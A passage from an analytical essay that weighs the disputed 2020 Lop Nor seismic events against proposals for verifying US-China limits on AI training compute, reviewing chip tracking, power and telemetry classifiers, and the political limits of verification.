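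The technical part of SWP's argument is much weaker. SWP multiplies the American estimate of 10 tonnes by 20 to 40 to account for decoupling, which gives 200 to 400 tonnes. It then argues that so large an explosion was probably nuclear, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This is circular, because the larger figure depends on assuming that somebody muffled the explosion, and hardly anyone would muffle a legal one. Without that assumption, the estimate is 10 tonnes or less, which conventional explosives could easily supply.

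SWP also interprets the two events, 12 seconds apart, as a blast followed by the collapse of its cavity, and says this is "precisely what happened". That is possible, and would fit Yeaw's mention of a single explosion. But a cavity collapses where the bomb went off, and the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are 59 kilometres apart. For SWP's explanation to hold, those coordinates would have to be badly wrong, which they may well be. Two small earthquakes or two separate blasts could also occur 12 seconds apart.

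SWP also argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes would be too large for a safety test, which checks that a warhead won't go off by accident. But Rodgers and Bermudez note that an American safety test in 1957 unexpectedly produced 500 tons. They list four possible explanations: an accident of this kind, a deliberate safety test, work on new warheads, and an experiment to learn what a muffled test looks like from outside. The last three would be intentional violations if they produced a self-sustaining chain reaction.

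SWP's practical advice is still sound despite these problems. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, also takes the charge seriously, because of the activity at Lop Nor and because the charge may rest on secret intelligence. Those are good reasons to investigate, but they aren't enough to conclude that China tested. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, a 17 February analysis from the Polish institute PISM, notes that no other government had confirmed the accusation.

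### What could still settle it

China could do the most to resolve the charge, with the least effort. The researchers who studied the May 2010 tremor in North Korea used Chinese seismic stations less than 200 kilometres from the source. Recordings from similar distances around Lop Nor could show where the 2020 events happened and whether the P-to-S ratio was high in every direction. If the events were far from the tunnels, that would nearly settle the question in China's favour. Locating them under the tunnels would not prove a nuclear test, but China would then have to explain what it had set off there.

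Other governments can do some of this without China. SWP says national stations also recorded the event, which is hard to reconcile with NORSAR's reliance on one good station. If such recordings exist, their owners could publish them. Analysts could also compare the 2020 signal with old recordings of Chinese tests. Liang cites a 2020 report by two Livermore researchers which suggests the treaty network could detect explosions of a few tons this way at known test sites. A close match would put the source near an old test, but a poor match would show little because the geology varies across the site.

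Radioactive gas would have been the best evidence, but nobody has announced a detection, and any xenon-133 at the site would have decayed years ago. The CTBTO still has its filter and gas measurements from the summer of 2020, and member states could re-examine them. A sealed test might have leaked no gas that reached a station, so only a positive result would help much.

An on-site inspection would face problems even if the treaty were in force. One inspection area could not cover both of the CTBTO's locations, let alone the test site as well, so seismologists would have to narrow the location first. Inspectors could then look for a cavity and for longer-lived fission products such as caesium-137. China's acknowledged underground tests also left caesium at Lop Nor, so inspectors would have to show that a sample came from 2020. Osugi suggests that advance notice of large chemical explosions,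 another measure in the treaty, might have prevented the suspicion. But that measure covers only explosions above 300 tonnes, and an ordinary chemical blast with this signal would have been about 5 tonnes.

The United States could show more of its intelligence, publicly or to a few governments that China trusts. SWP accepts that protecting sources is a good reason for withholding it. If the case rests mainly on the signal recorded in Kazakhstan, the United States may have little else to show.

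The two governments have at least been talking. *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026) summarises a September Wall Street Journal report that American officials had asked China to answer the charge in confidential talks in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for each side to visit the other's nuclear sites. A CNN source cited in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) said China had raised the idea first. The sites under discussion included the US Energy Department's national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Visits there might build some trust but would not show what happened near Lop Nor in 2020. Rodgers and Bermudez had proposed visits to the test sites themselves, including Lop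 Nor.

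## Proposals to verify limits on AI training

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House expected a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 20 November, Lawder and Chiacu reported that, according to the US Treasury secretary, the two presidents had reached an understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

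None of these announcements limits how AI models are trained or requires anyone to declare a training run. As of early December 2026, no agreement between the two countries appears to do either.

Daley has described an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance, and accept monitoring of, any training run above a set amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A run above that amount would otherwise be illegal. AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A technical office under joint control would compare these records with lists of chips and other evidence, and could ask for access to a site if it found discrepancies. Neither country would have to stop developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was training.

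Daley assumes that both governments value this warning more than the chance to surprise each other. That is plausible unless one of them expects a small lead to become permanent. That government would have little reason to join, however good the monitoring was.

### What a verifier could observe

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), running for days to months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, has surveyed ways to monitor these chips. MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 overview of a longer 2024 survey, recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres don't train AI and the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. Inspectors could almost immediately start counting chips and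 checking them for tampering.

Chips could also help confirm their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. MIRI warns that current chips aren't secure enough for this, because a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to fake the chip's location.

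A chip could also keep records of its work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters that would count clock cycles, or some other sign of activity, in a protected part of the chip. The chip would sign each reading with its key, so a verifier could confirm where the reading came from.

MIRI suggests that verifiers could then re-run some of the recorded work on hardware that both sides trust. Suppose that 1 percent of the entries in a log are false and that re-running a false entry always exposes it. A random sample of 300 entries would catch at least one with probability

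1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

The seven yearly inspections that the United States wanted in 1963 would have had only a 7 percent chance of reaching one hidden test among 100 unidentified events. Sampling works much better on the logs of declared chips, because hiding a large training run would require many false entries. Sampling these logs doesn't cover undeclared chips, which have none.

Satellites can photograph large data centres and their power supplies without anyone's permission, but they can't show what the chips are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from July 2025, therefore argues that without cooperation, countries can learn only the broad outline of each other's computing. A whistleblower could reveal both a hidden site and its purpose, but verifiers can't count on one coming forward.

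Counting chips requires little judgment, but working out what they are doing is a classification problem, much like telling explosions from earthquakes. The main task is to distinguish training from inference, which means running an already trained model, because both can use the same chips and Daley's agreement restricts only training.

### How well software recognises training

Nvidia's chips already measure their own power draw, temperature, memory use and several other quantities. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such measurements every second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their random forest correctly classified 98.2 percent of half-minute stretches as training or something else. It detected 98.9 percent of the training stretches and mislabeled 3.06 percent of the others as training.

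Those rates imply that nearly two-thirds of the test data was training. Suppose that at a monitored site training made up only 1 percent of the stretches. The chance that a flag was correct would then be

(0.989 × 0.01) ÷ (0.989 × 0.01 + 0.0306 × 0.99) ≈ 25 percent.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari also spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier. It caught at least 90 percent of the training in 15 of 20 families of disguise it had not seen before. It did worst against an evader who knew how an earlier version worked, catching 43 to 87 percent. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several GPUs at once, which is reassuring because large runs need many, although the tests used no more than eight.

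These results hold only if the readings are genuine. The operator controls the software that reports them, so Rahman and Tajdari say verification would also need tamper-resistant hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the chip's own readings by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

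Training is recognisable partly because each training step has stages that inference lacks. The chip first runs the model forward, as in inference, then works backward to find how each of the model's numbers should change, and finally updates them. Memory speed mostly limits the update, so the chip briefly draws less power.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Their software caught at least 99 percent of cases for three disguises that it had not seen in training, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. An extra rule raised the lowest figure to 98 percent. They designed the rule after seeing that disguise, so this result is weaker evidence of how the software would handle a new one.

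A single power meter for a whole facility would be less intrusive than a probe on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether such a meter could detect training. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their combined power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm in the paper's model because servers keep adding and removing requests. Delays and overheating make the training rhythm drift, so the paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that can follow it.

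On simulated data, the method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 percent of the five-minute stretches it examined. That rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at one innocent facility. The researchers therefore combined the evidence over time. For each stretch they calculated p, roughly the share of innocent stretches that look at least as much like training, and turned it into a score:

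e = 1 ÷ (2√p).

They multiplied the scores together and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A stretch with p = 0.01 scores 5, so five in a row bring the product to 3,125 and set off the alarm. A stretch with p = 0.5 scores about 0.7, which lowers the product. If the stretches are independent, an innocent facility has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long the verifier watches.

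Real facilities may not meet that condition. Kimpson and colleagues point out that large batches of inference and equipment that controls power can both follow a rhythm like that of training. An innocent facility with either could look suspicious in stretch after stretch, and multiplying the scores would make the verifier increasingly confident in the wrong conclusion. Repeated checks on a mine blast are misleading in the same way.

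The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute stretches. Over a full day, the combined test still caught 87 percent of the 200 simulated runs that used this disguise. Watching longer would have helped little with the 26 it missed, because for 25 of them the evidence did not grow over time. In a small experiment, an operator using the disguise needed 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

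*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) later described software that learned what the declared work on one GPU looked like and flagged everything else, rather than learning to recognise training. It caught all 188 sessions of hidden training in a day of test recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Bowers and Selby saw a similar appeal in looking for events that don't resemble earthquakes.

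The check depends heavily on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the GPU's idle time, a fault that a verifier would notice immediately. In another test, the software had still not learned what idling looked like, but Kimpson used idle recordings to help set the alarm threshold. The software gave those recordings such high scores that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 training sessions and raised no false alarms.

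That monitor would have seemed to work perfectly to a verifier who checked just its false alarms, but it flagged only 0.17 percent of the known training it was tested on. A dishonest operator could also corrupt the reference recordings, and Kimpson found that such a test would not always reveal this.

| Source of the readings | Main result | Hardest disguise tested | Errors on innocent work |
|---|---|---|---|
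| Counters inside the GPU | 98.2% of stretches classified correctly | 43–87% caught | 3.06% of stretches |
| Probe on the GPU's power cables | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with the extra rule | Included in the 3% misclassified |
| Simulated meter for a whole facility | At least 96% of undisguised training caught | 27% of stretches caught, but 87% of runs within a day | 1% of stretches, 0.1% of facilities |
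| Probe, compared with recordings of declared work | All 188 hidden sessions caught | At least 99.9% of stretches caught | 0.6% of stretches during inference, 0.1% when idle |

None of the four studies used measurements from a real training run on thousands of chips. Scale could help a verifier, because many chips working together leave more evidence, but it also multiplies false alarms. If every GPU in a cluster of 10,000 raised one false alarm per 8.8 hours, the verifier would get about 27,000 a day. (One alarm is far too few to measure the rate properly.)

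### Measuring the size of a run

Recognising training would not be enough to enforce Daley's agreement, because undeclared training below the threshold would be legal. The verifier would also have to estimate the size of each run, as seismologists did for Soviet tests under the 150-kiloton limit. Training compute is roughly

number of chips × maximum speed × share of that speed achieved × time.

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that rate, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Rahman and Tajdari note that an American executive order used that figure as its reporting threshold from October 2023 until January 2025. If the verifier wrongly assumed 30 percent, the estimate would be 7.5 × 10²⁵, and a run at the threshold would seem well below it. Counting the chips more carefully wouldn't correct this error,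 just as adding seismic stations couldn't correct for the rock under Nevada.

Power readings could provide a separate estimate. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power record allows. But according to Kimpson and colleagues, total energy use only weakly limits computation when the operator is trying to cheat. They also say their meter would detect small, permitted training runs but would measure the size of each one poorly.

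Negotiators would also have to define what counts as one training run. A nuclear test is usually a distinct event, even if its size is uncertain, but a company could spread training over several sites or countries. Daley asks how an agreement should add up the parts. Any answer would be partly a legal choice, so better sensors would not be enough to settle the question.

### How far the seismic precedent applies

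The biggest difference is that seismic waves leave the country where they start. Even if China refuses to allow stations near Lop Nor, waves from a large explosion there will still reach Kazakhstan. A power meter works only where somebody has installed it. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that their probe would need physical access to the chips and probably continuous monitoring on site.

Even excellent meters and classifiers would reveal nothing about a data centre that the verifier didn't know existed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a similar failure at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq came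 close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections. An AI agreement would likewise need chip tracking, intelligence and whistleblowers to find undeclared data centres.

The signature of training is also easier to change than that of an explosion. An underground explosion pushes rock outward whoever sets it off, but the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues look for depends on chips training in step, which is an engineering choice. Rahman and Tajdari point to a difference in energy use that is harder to change. Working backward through a model takes about twice as much computation as running it forward, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. But energy use alone can't distinguish training from inference, because inference on three times as much text would use about the same energy, and the verifier may not know how much text the chips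 processed.

A compute threshold would also go out of date as algorithms improve. The CTBT avoids this problem because it bans every nuclear explosion, regardless of the bomb's design. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a run at one-eighth of the threshold could match a model that had once needed the full amount. Governments could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more companies and harmless runs, and the verifier would have more false alarms to investigate.

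Models can also become more capable without new training if they use more computing when they answer a question. Daley still defends training compute as a near-term measure because a very large training run is relatively visible and can leave evidence before the model is finished, but he regards it as a temporary warning sign rather than a measure of what a model can do.

Seismologists have decades of data on real events, including the 409 explosions that the British group used to re-examine the mb-Ms rule. AI verifiers have no comparable archive of frontier training runs, and measurements of whole data centres are mostly confidential. But they can create examples of ordinary training and inference whenever they like, while a test ban prevents seismologists from setting off nuclear explosions to calibrate their instruments. The computing studies also tested disguised training, whereas the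 published work on seismic classifiers doesn't seem to have tested disguised explosions. Nobody has a record of how a determined government would hide a large training run, or how often one would try.

Unlike a nuclear explosion, a large training run can last for weeks, so a verifier could catch it before the model is finished. The CTBT would require inspectors to arrive within six days of a request, which would be quick enough for a month-long run if suspicion arose early. A warning is of little use once the developer has trained and copied the model, so Daley wants monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

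### Can governments prepare in time?

Baker thinks preparation could make these problems about as manageable as those of nuclear arms control. A government might resist revealing where its data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. By Baker's rough calculations, inspecting chips would cost no more money and interrupt no more work than states already accept for nuclear facilities. Baker recommends developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and starting with a limited system that governments can expand later, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones.

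The argument is persuasive for each obstacle separately, but different nuclear treaties overcame different obstacles, and an AI agreement might face most of them at once. Baker also reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures. This is encouraging, though some violations may have gone undiscovered.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Under one of their schemes, states would put verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse confidential information without revealing it. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions: that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armed forces and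 intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.

Those assumptions make their conclusion more credible than one that relied on AI training staying concentrated in a few huge buildings, but it is still a forecast about equipment that somebody has to develop and install. They are much less optimistic about AI in weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited even after five years. The reported understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI would therefore probably be harder to verify than a limit on training.

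MIRI thinks simple measures such as inspectors and cameras could help before secure chips are ready. It wants governments to halt or limit AI development, so it has a reason to present verification as achievable. But it says that methods based on power or network activity are hard to make reliable against an adversary. The 2026 studies partly support this, since the classifiers did very well against most disguises and much worse against a few.

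In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for measures that could start sooner. Krawec examined 24 IAEA tools and rated a public database of news, research papers, shipping information and other open sources as highly feasible. The IAEA already runs such a system for nuclear activity. Software collects and ranks the material, and analysts discard irrelevant items and correct the labels, much as analysts in Vienna correct the automatic bulletin.

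Krawec rated voluntary reporting by AI companies as moderately feasible, and compulsory lists of hardware as the least feasible of the three measures discussed in detail. Daley's agreement would depend on such lists. They were rated low because no international body could demand them, but an agreement could create such a body. An open-source database would be easier to set up but unlikely to expose a training run that a government was trying to hide.

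### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Monitoring a data centre in China could reveal a great deal about the country's AI industry and armed forces, whereas a seismometer outside China reveals little about either. Daley says that records of chip use might show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do military work. Even a series of summary reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and hiring data.

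Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as preserving privacy because it never reads a model's weights or training data. That is an advantage, but it doesn't address Daley's concern about what timing and power use reveal. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models. A slower meter may be safer, and the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated needs only two readings a second, while Gargiulo and Kulp's probe takes ten million.

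Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to check compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are easy to see and distinguish, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centres fall in between, because they are large and visible but the same chips can serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency.

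Daley thinks better analysis can reduce the chances of an agreement. If the verifier can infer more from each piece of data, the inspected country will want to hand over less. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, so the other country demands more access, which makes the inspected country even more worried about spying.

This mechanism is plausible, but Daley doesn't show how often it has prevented an agreement. Harack and colleagues describe the opposite effect late in the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of possible agreements and eventually helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. The effect probably depends on whether an improvement mainly helps the verifier check compliance or also reveals other information. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate the two and let the inspected country check what information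 left the site. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

*Trust but Quantify*, a project by Wan, Miars and colleagues from a two-day research event at Uppsala University, tried to measure how much verification governments have accepted. It scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how much access inspectors had and whether inspections were automatic. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions.

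| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I, on US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START, its later successor | 56.84 |
| INF, on US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| The 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies, on observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |

Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to political symmetry, because Washington and Moscow both had reasons to demand strict checks and the ability to carry them out. That would be good news for a US-Chinese agreement. The Iran deal doesn't fit this explanation well, since it put the limits and inspections on Iran alone. The researchers also chose the weights behind the scores themselves. The scores describe how strict each agreement was on paper, not whether it caught violations. Wan and colleagues expect reporting requirements to be easier to transfer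 to AI than deep access to models and training data.

### How much doubt to accept

Even if the two governments solved the problem of secrecy, they would still have to decide how much cheating they could risk missing. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, as Daley summarises it, treats this as a political decision. Measurements can show what a system is likely to detect, but not how much of the remaining risk a government should accept.

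Supporters and opponents of an agreement could accept the same results for the simulated power meter and still disagree about whether it was good enough. The meter caught 87 percent of the best-hidden runs within a day, and hiding them nearly doubled the computing needed. A supporter could say that few governments would use that much extra computing for a 13 percent chance of escaping detection. An opponent could reply that one hidden run might be enough to gain a decisive lead.

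Evidence still matters when the standard is political. A verifier that caught only 10 percent of hidden runs would do little to reassure even a very tolerant government, and better measurements eventually ruled out the most extreme claims about Soviet tests. Gallagher's point is more useful against opponents who treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible, as some did with decoupling. Daley expects the same tactic in debates about AI.

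Daley proposes agreeing in advance on what kinds of cheating a verification system must withstand. Independent teams would then test the system, disclose who funded them and publish the uncertainty in their results, while keeping the most sensitive methods secret. Governments could start this work before they had an agreement, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for the test ban. That group worked for two decades, but Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

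There is some unofficial work to build on. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) discusses verification through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust. According to the paper, some of these methods are more mature than others, and finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and testing with public authorities and industry.
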